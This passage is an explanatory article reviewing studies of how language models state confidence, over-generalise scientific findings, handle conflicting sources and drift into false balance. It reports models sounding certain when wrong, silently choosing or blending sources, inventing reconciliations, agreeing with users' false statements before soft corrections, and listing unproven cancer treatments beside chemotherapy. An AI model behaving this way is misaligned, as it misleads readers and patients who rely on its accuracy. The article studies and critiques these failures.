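Gemini gave two-thirds of its answers a confidence of 100%, but it was right on those about as often as it was overall (78%), so a 100 seems to carry almost no information. The paper also reports that a right answer from Gemini had about a 79% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, which would make its percentages fairly useful. These results don't fit together, because with so many ties and so little difference in accuracy, the chance could not be much above 60%. Averaging over three sets of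 questions may blur the figures somewhat, but probably not by that much. This doubt doesn't affect the share of answers given at 100%, which is a simple count.

Percentages can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for picking out errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. If it gets 70 of 100 questions right and writes "70% sure" after every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the percentages don't help the user find the 30 wrong answers.

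"87% sure" looks more considered than "90% sure", and models seldom write it, but nothing in Dai and Wang's results suggests that the last digit means anything. They tried coarser scales and found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model, so about 20 steps were enough for these models and the rest only added noise. On a measure where 1 means that a model's confidence reflects everything that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse.

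We know less about how much a percentage changes when someone asks the same question again. Dai and Wang set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero, so each model gave its most likely reply every time. Ordinary chatbots leave some room for chance. If the tunnel theory is right, ranges should shift from one attempt to the next, because each attempt would use a different slice.

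When Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the ratings still clustered near the top. A rating of 90 means 90% confidence on the usual scale but only 75% on this one, because 90 is three-quarters of the way from 60 to 100. The models also still tended to give round numbers on odd scales such as 0 to 73. This suggests that a stated percentage partly reflects writing habits, such as the use of multiples of five, and only partly the model's confidence in its answer.

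### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A claim can also be too exact or too sweeping without containing a number. For example, "the drug works" omits the limits stated in "The drug worked in 26 weeks of treatment in these patients."

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how well models keep such limits. The study collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 on full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee checked each summary and its original for three kinds of broad conclusion: a general statement with no quantity attached ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation to act. If the summary had one and the original didn't, the model had broadened the claim.

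Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it added the claim that the drug is safe.

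The table gives the results for the newer models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The last column shows the results when the model was told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, when asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
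| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, with the exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. The paper says LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but the shares are 89% and 20%, a ratio of about 4.5. A share of 89% means odds of about eight to one, and a share of 20% means odds of one to four, so the odds ratio is around 32 before statistical adjustments bring it to 39. The finding that models were nearly five times as likely to over-generalise as the experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, is also based on an odds ratio, 4.85. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* repeats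 "nearly five times as likely" without explaining this.

Claude's good result should also be read with caution. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, and the university's release repeats their advice to prefer Claude. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries were broad, twice as many as among the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance. ChatGPT-4.5 had 41 broad summaries, and its difference narrowly passed the threshold. The two models performed about equally well, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better than the rest of the newer group.

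Peters and Chin-Yee judged whether the summaries were faithful to the text, not whether their broad conclusions were true. That standard is fair for someone who asked only for a summary, but readers often want to know what a result means for them now, and many present-tense statements about medicine are well supported. The release calls up to 73% of the summaries "inaccurate", which goes further than the study did.

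Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025, and developers have since replaced those models. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, but that trend covers only early 2025 and the year or two before it, and may not have continued. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up that did not repeat the tests, compares how ordinary readers, scientists and ChatGPT-5 interpret general statements about research. It suggests that models overuse such statements because they overestimate how credible the statements are.

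Papers written since chatbots arrived offer some indirect evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) counted cautious words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine learning abstracts and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This could be because researchers let models polish their prose, but we can't tell from the count whether models or the researchers themselves removed the words.

### The case for exact numbers

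A model that rounds every figure or uses only words can also mislead readers. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave no number, only "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are stated vaguely. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast, for example,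 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then made the forecasts vaguer by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into a few equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored them again. Seven bins correspond to the phrases that American intelligence analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

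| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. The increases in their scores look so large partly because the scores were close to zero to begin with, but better forecasters do lose more accuracy when their estimates are rounded. Untrained people are almost as accurate with seven words as with a hundred numbers.

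These comparisons show that seven categories are too few for a good forecaster, but not that 73% is better than 70%. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, as with the models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which superforecasters tended to use single percentage points while typical forecasters preferred multiples of ten, but adds that finer forecasts aren't automatically better.

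No one appears to have published the rounding test for AI forecasters, although it requires only a list of forecasts and outcomes. The result would depend on how good the forecasters are, which is disputed. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reports that human experts easily beat o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 (lower is better). But 0.0225 appears to be the experts' median score, and their mean is 0.1573. If o3's score is a mean, it should be compared with the experts' mean, and o3 did better.

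Rounding could even improve a model's percentages. Friedman and colleagues considered this possibility for people, since a vaguer forecast is usually a less extreme one, and it turned out to be wrong for them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Dai and Wang's quiz questions, it would be right. Its answers marked 100 were correct 79% of the time, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. With seven bins, every 100 would become 92.9, and the error would fall to about 0.185. The exact figure was overconfident, and rounding happened to move it towards the truth. (Lowering it to 79 would have worked better still.)

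### What rounding costs

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second comes from stating the wrong number. If the right figure is 73%, the first term is 0.1971. Saying 70% instead adds 0.03², or 0.0009, which makes the score about half a percent worse. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, so 70% is a good answer, especially if the speaker couldn't have told 73% from 70%.

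Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and the answer is 1%. By the same formula the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081, less than a tenth of the penalty for rounding 73% to 70%. But the forecast is ten times too high. Suppose a flood would do $10 million of damage to a factory, and a barrier costs $50,000 a year. At a yearly flood risk of 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the owner should buy the barrier. At 0.1% the expected loss is only $10,000, less than the barrier costs. If the true risk were 1% and the answer were 0.1%, the owner would wrongly leave the factory unprotected.

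Whether rounding does harm depends on how we measure the harm, as a commenter points out in *precision of sets of forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, rounding 0.1% to 1% adds about three times as much penalty as rounding 73% to 70%. Friedman and colleagues mostly avoided it because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, and 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

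The choice of score also matters to developers, who can use such scores as rewards in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same open model, GPT-OSS-120b, with five different scores. In theory all five reward an honest probability, but the model trained on the Brier score was better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the smallest calibration error.

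For probabilities in the middle of the scale, a multiple of five or ten is usually precise enough. Extra digits can matter a great deal near 0% and 100%, but they are also hardest to justify there. Telling 0.1% from 1% by counting would require records of many hundreds of similar cases. An error rate of one in five on answers labelled certain gives no reason to think a model can make that distinction unaided.

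### A figure with nothing attached

Qin and Andriushchenko print a reply from GPT-5.1 to a question about Montreal's population in 2027. It gives an estimate of about 4.76 million, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It also includes what would lead to each end of the range and a note that the figures are for the metropolitan area, not the city proper. An answer of just "4,763,218" would look more precise but would leave out the range, the reasons for it and the area covered.

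That number might be close, and it might even come from an official projection in the model's training data. But the reader can't tell whether it is a projection or a guess, or whether it covers the city proper or the metropolitan area, which has more than twice as many people. The seven digits don't indicate the margin of error, because a model can produce seven digits as easily as two. Spitale and Germani (2026) make a similar point about AI summaries of research in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*. They think how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover what is missing.

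A reader can infer from a figure in a model's answer that it was a likely thing for the model to write. If the fact appears often in the training text, as the height of Mount Everest does, that is decent evidence that the figure is right. For next year's population or a small company's revenue, it is a reason to look for the figure in another source. If nobody has published one, the reader can ask the model for a 90% range and how it got there, but should expect the truth to fall outside that range closer to one time in four than one in ten.

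## What does a model do when its sources contradict each other?

Suppose one history of a battle gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate how a language model could fail a reader. Their arithmetic mean is 8,250, and their geometric mean, which differs from both figures by the same factor, is about 4,740. Neither history supports either mean. If the true figure is 1,500, then 8,250 is more than five times that number, and if it is 15,000, then 8,250 is just over half of it.

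A model with both histories in its input can do four things. It can report that one source gives 15,000 and the other 1,500. It can pick one figure without mentioning the other and write "about 15,000". It can invent a compromise, such as "around 8,000". Or it can invent an explanation that makes both sources true, for example that the larger figure includes the wounded and the smaller one counts only the dead, when neither source says so. A reader would have trouble catching the invented explanation because it looks like careful work.

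### Two accounts of the same night

Creanga and colleagues studied how Wikipedia's language editions describe three disputed events in Romanian history. Each edition has its own volunteer writers, who mostly cite historians from their own country. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the 1330 Battle of Posada, between Wallachia and Hungary, contained 119 citations in total, but only two of the cited works appeared in more than one edition. About 91% of the citations in the Romanian article supported the Romanian account, while the Hungarian article cited the two sides about equally. So a chatbot that searched only in Romanian might find little conflict to report.

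The researchers tested prompts on another event, Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles about, for example, whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination. They then tried four instructions for summarising the claims, and a second model scored the results from 0 to 1. The researchers defined a neutral summary as one that describes the dispute accurately and attributes each claim without taking sides, even if it doesn't find a middle position.

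| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each claim, don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain request did worst. The model often adopted one side's version, for instance on whether the attack succeeded, which is silent choice or close to it. Creanga and colleagues call this failure a hallucinated consensus, although the term suggests blending. They mention averaging only in their discussion, as a hypothetical case involving the two casualty figures.

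The perfect score for the last instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction more or less spelled out the scoring criteria, another model did the scoring, and the test covered a single event. The diplomatic report summaries also scored 1.00 for preserving the conflict, which is more surprising because telling a model to satisfy both sides might be expected to produce vague compromises.

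### How often the conflict goes unmentioned

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models longer texts containing two contradictory statements and asked them for a person's name. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every answer gave one name and left out the alternative. The prompt told the models to answer with only the full name, which left little room to mention the conflict. But when the researchers removed that instruction in some of the tests, the models still missed or ignored a large majority of the contradictions.

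A model may fail to report a contradiction even when told to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases, and in more than a third of those it still backed one document. In one case, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model answered 1989, which is wrong, without mentioning the disagreement. Larger models probably follow such an instruction better.

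Instructions can conflict too. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, or risk-seeking and risk-averse adviser. The prompt gave both roles equal authority and included no rule for choosing between them. When the researchers asked directly whether the model could satisfy both roles, 72% of replies acknowledged a conflict. When they set the model an ordinary task, only 22% of answers said the roles were incompatible, while another 36% hinted at tension and 42% didn't mention the conflict.

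Lee and colleagues also classified what the answers did about the clash:

| What the answer did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Followed one role and dropped the other | 45% |
| Combined the two in a compromise | 30% |
| Answered separately for each role | 23% |
| Refused | 2% |

They coded disclosure separately, so some of the 45% may have acknowledged the conflict before taking a side. Advice can also reasonably serve two aims at once, so a compromise between two roles isn't false in the way that a figure of 8,250 casualties would be. However, 35% of the compromises leaned towards one role. In the buyer and seller tasks, 62% leaned towards the buyer and only 30% sat at the midpoint. A seller who relied on an answer that leaned towards the buyer would probably have thought it was even-handed.

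Models can fail to report a conflict even when they have an easy way to do it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about invented people, buildings and events. Two tables gave different values for the same fact, such as a date of birth, and nothing in the input showed which was right. One of the options was "Can't be answered". When the tables had no named source, eight of 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%.

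### Which source wins

Schuster and colleagues left that option out of their main experiment, so each model had to pick a side. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts, and measured how much each label changed the probability of an answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both agencies and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. Taken together, the models ranked agencies first and newspapers second.

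That ranking is defensible as a rough rule, but repetition overturned it. When the researchers printed a social media user's table twice, the models moved towards it by about 30 percentage points on average, and all of them favoured it over the government's table, even though nobody new had confirmed the claim. When the researchers instead named two different users as supporting a single table, the shift was only about six points and the models still favoured the government's. A second source therefore had little effect unless the text was also repeated. This could matter in retrieval, where a search can easily return several copies of the same press release.

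Users can't reliably learn these preferences by asking the model. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when it had to choose between conflicting sources.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of 16 risk readings and a written summary that contradicted them, then asked whether the next reading would be high or low. When nothing else distinguished the sources, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, while Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text. When one source was more recent, most models followed it, as they should have. The models were worse at discounting a source that the prompt marked as unreliable.

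This last comparison depends on how the researchers signalled each cue. They gave recency as explicit timestamps, but made the numbers unreliable by deleting half the readings. Eight readings can still show a clear trend, so relying on them wasn't obviously unreasonable. Relying on the forecasts is harder to excuse. The researchers added a wrong prediction and told the model it came from a tool that had analysed the same observations. Qwen3 and Gemma often adopted it, and when the observations came before the forecast, the models' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero.

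The order of the evidence also mattered, but the studies disagree about how. Carletti and colleagues found that the source printed last had more influence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the first passage had more influence in summaries. The study estimated each passage's contribution by measuring how much more likely the summary became when that passage was present. In summaries about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution for Llama-3.1-8B. These questions had about three passages each, so an equal share would have been roughly a third. The first passage dominated to some extent in all seven models tested.

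The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that one asked for a single choice and the other for several sentences of prose. Nobody has tested this explanation, and there is not yet a general rule about whether a model favours what it reads first or last. An uneven summary isn't always wrong, because giving weak evidence equal space would be false balance.

### One number from four sources

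All these experiments gave the model a set of answers to choose from. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) asked for a number instead, so a model could blend the conflicting figures. Six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then had to give a single estimate.

In one case the other sources put the figure at about 82%, while an analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on "around 52-55%", a range that contains neither figure. Pradhan and Goley measure the pull of the dissenting source as

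(estimate − average of the others) / (dissenting figure − average of the others)

A result of 0 means the model stayed with the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. An estimate of 55% gives (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.82, so the model moved most of the way towards the analyst's figure.

The analyst also reported a 95% interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, supposedly from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would give an interval about four percentage points wide, not 0.06. In its reasoning, Claude called the interval suspicious but still decided to give the analyst significant weight, so false precision in a source helped shape the answer. The table shows how far a lone dissenter who described a plausible method moved the answer on average, first with valid statistics and then with impossible ones.

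| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

When shown the claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. They also criticised every valid claim they saw, so a criticism alone was little evidence of a flaw. For return on advertising, one of the other two subjects, they rarely found the specific flaw even when they saw the claim by itself.

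Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that this made the models sceptical of statistics in general, because trust in valid ones fell too. That conclusion seems too strong for some of the models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05.

An average pull of 0.64 could come from a model that blends its sources or from one that picks a single source each time. With the customer figures, a model that answered 61% every time would produce that average, and so would one that answered 49% in 64 trials out of 100 and 82% in the rest. Claude's answers of 52–55% show that blending happens, but the averages don't show how often. The models also had to give one number, so they couldn't simply report that the sources disagreed. A weighted estimate can be legitimate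 if the author explains the weights, but a reader couldn't check the weights behind a bare "54%".

### What the model registers

The 72% in the experiment with roles suggests that models often leave out conflicts they can recognise. Experiments on models' internal states also suggest this. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B matched inputs, one with conflicting evidence and one with consistent evidence, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's internal state. For most of the six types of conflict they tested, which ranged from outdated facts to differing opinions, the classifier would rate a conflicting input as more likely to contain a conflict than a consistent one at least 85% of the time.

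A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the internal state and see whether the answer changes, which they call steering. Assefa and Cho found a pattern in Qwen 0.8B that indicated which document the answer would come from. Normally about half the answers came from the second document. When they strengthened the pattern in one direction, the share rose to 75%, and in the other direction it fell to 32%. A random change of the same size made almost no difference.

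Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different, weaker pattern, which was clearest in a later layer, just before the answer began. The researchers steered the model towards disclosure in 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction to describe the disagreement, and at best it acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them. So in this model, choosing a source and telling the reader about the choice seem to be partly separate. The researchers also found the two patterns in different places in a second small model, Gemma 3 1B, but they didn't try to steer its disclosure.

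Detecting a conflict is also different from identifying which side has the bad evidence. Pradhan and Goley trained classifiers on two models to detect impossible statistics. The classifiers worked fairly well when the model read one claim alone, but did little better than chance when it read all four sources. In the message thread, those models may have had much less information to work with than their performance on single claims suggests.

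### Explanations that make both sources true

Some contradictions disappear on closer reading. A town had 9,000 residents in one source and 12,000 in another because the counts were 20 years apart. Yang and colleagues used the example of two correct diagnoses of the same patient, one naming a broad syndrome and the other the specific germ that caused it. In some of their other examples, two people share a name. Readers need the model to explain such differences, but doing so isn't always easy. On questions where the model had to work out which claim was true at which time, GPT-5 did best of the seven models and got only 68% right.

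These explanations are justified only if something in the evidence supports them, such as a date on each count or a definition in a footnote. Without that support, the model is inventing an explanation. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested how well models can do this. In one example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements can be true if it is her job to buy coffee for her coworkers.

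The researchers gave 13 models 195 pairs of apparently contradictory sentences and asked for a plausible explanation of each pair. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the first sentence and a judge model that read it accepted that the second sentence followed. Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, who agreed with each other about as much. Longer reasoning was associated with lower success rates, even after the researchers accounted for how contradictory people had found each pair.

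Nobody checked whether the explanations were true, and for most of these sentences there would have been nothing to check. Chan and colleagues say that in practical use someone would have to test the explanations against further evidence. Until then, a high score means a model is good at making contradictions look resolved. That's useful to a historian who wants hypotheses about why two chronicles differ, but dangerous in an answer that presents a hypothesis as a finding. An answer can still include a hypothesis if it's labeled as one, as in "The larger figure may include the wounded, though neither source says so."

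The models in this experiment invented explanations because the researchers told them to. None of the studies here counted how often a chatbot does this without being told to, so we know less about how common this response is than how common the other three are.

### Why would a model blend?

Creanga and colleagues suggest that a plain request for a summary fails because it encourages the model to produce a single coherent account, as people tend to do. This could plausibly explain blending, since "around 8,000 casualties" fits into a narrative more smoothly than two figures that differ by a factor of ten. They do show that the wording of the request matters, at least for one battle. But coherence would explain picking one side equally well, and their model often did that.

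Some prompts can encourage a model both to report disagreement and to omit it. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt for a three-paragraph report that synthesises several documents while "minimizing factual conflicts" and acknowledging conflicting viewpoints. A model could meet the requirement to minimize conflicts by leaving the disagreement out.

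Lee and colleagues tested wording more systematically. Models more often answered separately for each role when the prompt named the two one after the other ("As A… As B…"). If the prompt merged their traits without naming the roles, models more often followed one and dropped the other. These differences were almost nine times as large as those between paraphrases of the same instruction. The one-sided answers to merged prompts are odd for the coherence theory, since blending might have seemed the natural result.

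The most obvious cause of blending is a demand for a single figure, which Pradhan and Goley's experiment imposed. They didn't compare it with a version that let the model give two figures or a range, so we can't tell how much of the blending the demand caused. Preference training may also contribute, because raters may like diplomatic answers, but none of these experiments tested its effect on blending. The most tested explanation is that models fail to notice conflicts, but this only partly explains why they don't mention them.

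Across these studies, silently choosing one source is the more common fault. It was the main fault when models searched for names in longer texts and when they answered questions using two documents, and it seems to have caused the error in the plain summary of the night attack. When roles conflicted, one-sided answers also outnumbered compromises, by 45% to 30%, though not all of the one-sided answers were silent.

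But the lead is partly an effect of the questions. A model can't average two names, or give an answer in between when it has to choose A or B. The one experiment that asked for numbers didn't let the models report a conflict. Averaging might be much more common for casualties, prices and percentages than these results suggest. To find out, researchers would need to give a model the figures 15,000 and 1,500 and ask an ordinary question about the battle, without restricting the form of the answer.

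## Do chatbots present settled questions as open?

People mostly worry about false balance on subjects such as climate change, vaccines and evolution, where scientists overwhelmingly agree and part of the public doesn't. Several research teams have looked for it in chatbots' answers since 2025. Their results differ, partly because they tested different models and asked in different ways. Models did fairly well when asked directly about a famous dispute. They did worse when the user asked for a list of options, or mentioned a false statement while asking for something else.

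### Alternatives to chemotherapy

In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026. The raters judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to the BMJ Group press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

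The raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but the press release gives no separate count of it. The 50% also includes answers that were wrong or left out important context, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots present settled questions as open.

For example, the researchers asked chatbots which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* reports that the chatbots warned that alternative treatments are unproven, but gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy. Tiller fears that such an answer could lead a patient to forgo treatment that works. The replies are a partial case of false balance because they included a warning, though someone skimming them would see a list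 of options.

The form of the question made a large difference, as the counts given by Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, show:

| Type of question | Highly problematic answers | Answers with no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 51 |
| Closed, often with one correct answer | 9 | 75 |

Open questions typically called for a list, and a list tends to give each entry about the same space. This could produce false balance even if every entry were accurate, but the audit wasn't designed to separate the effect of lists from the effect of open questions in general.

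Some of the published details are hard to reconcile. BMJ Group says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, while Futurism gives that share, 58%, for both kinds of problematic answer combined. Futurism is probably right, since only 49 of all 250 answers were highly problematic and the chatbots didn't differ significantly overall. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the answers contained few caveats or disclaimers, but 179 of the 250 recommended a medical professional, according to Ticong's figures. Perhaps the researchers didn't count "ask your doctor" as a caveat about the evidence. That distinction would be useful, because such advice doesn't tell a reader which of the listed treatments work.

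Tiller and his colleagues deliberately wrote questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have made problematic answers look more common than they are. In HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, Tiller defends the approach by arguing that someone who already believes in raw milk will phrase their searches that way. That seems fair, but it supports conclusions about questions from people who already hold such beliefs, not about health questions in general.

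Developers have also replaced all of these models since February 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of answers about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 replies. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. Wrist injuries attract little misinformation, though, so the two studies aren't a fair comparison of old and new models.

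In 2025, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about three-quarters of their answers had no problems. They did much worse on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Developers may have worked harder on the best-known subjects, or the training text may contain more good rebuttals of vaccine myths than of claims about sports supplements.

### Corrections that are easy to miss

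Users can also mention a false belief without asking whether it is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on such messages, using false statements made from the wrong options in multiple-choice exam questions. For a question about how often sunspots increase, for example, one wrong option was "every hundred years" (the cycle lasts about 11 years). In each message, either a student mentioned a false statement and asked for search terms or study resources, or a professor mentioned one and asked for academic papers. The messages were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

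The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. About 45% of the replies with an objection also included agreement or praise, which amounts to 29.4% of all replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the agreement first. The models objected less when the user said the statement came from a textbook than when the user said it came from a friend, and they objected more when the researchers just asked whether it was true.

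Some of the objections made an error sound like a matter of debate. The researchers classed "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as an indirect objection, along with hedges and suggestions of a better alternative. If a student gets the length of the sunspot cycle wrong, that phrase implies that opinion is shifting on a question astronomers have answered. This is false balance even though no opposing view is presented, because the reader learns that the statement has a weakness but not that it is false.

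A soft objection can be appropriate, because exam writers sometimes make a wrong option partly true, or true in other circumstances. "An oversimplification" may then be the accurate description. The study's labels record how a model phrased its objection but don't show whether a blunter one was warranted.

The researchers also tested how 300 English, German and Chinese speakers responded to such replies. Each participant rated false statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) before and after reading a model's reply. The table shows how often participants rated a false statement inaccurate after reading the reply.

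| Objection in the reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, with no agreement | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Plain correction, with no agreement | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Among English and German speakers, only plain corrections reliably shifted the ratings in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly did so significantly. The researchers hadn't expected this result, and it is a reason not to assume that blunt corrections work for everyone. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the other groups, so language may not be the cause of the difference.

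Even a plain correction failed more than half the time, possibly because people didn't see it. Replies in the wider experiment averaged about 47 lines, and two or three of those lines contained an objection. Participants were also paid to read answers to someone else's question. Students preparing for their own exam might read more carefully, or they might copy the search terms and skip the rest.

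### When the user sounds sceptical

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to drift towards what the user seems to believe, leads to false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, gave 135,000 replies to the same questions from users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

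None of the models resorted to false balance on climate change. Cheon had a judge model score the replies for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near zero however sceptical the user sounded. Cheon also counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two sides. Llama used assertive phrases almost three times as often with the strongly sceptical user as with the neutral one, while its rates of hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. A judge that compared matched pairs of replies also rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen became somewhat more assertive in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

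Llama's reaction may not be ideal. The evidence for human-caused warming is the same whoever asks, so a well-calibrated answer should express the same confidence to everyone. A sceptic may need to hear more of the evidence, but that doesn't justify sounding surer.

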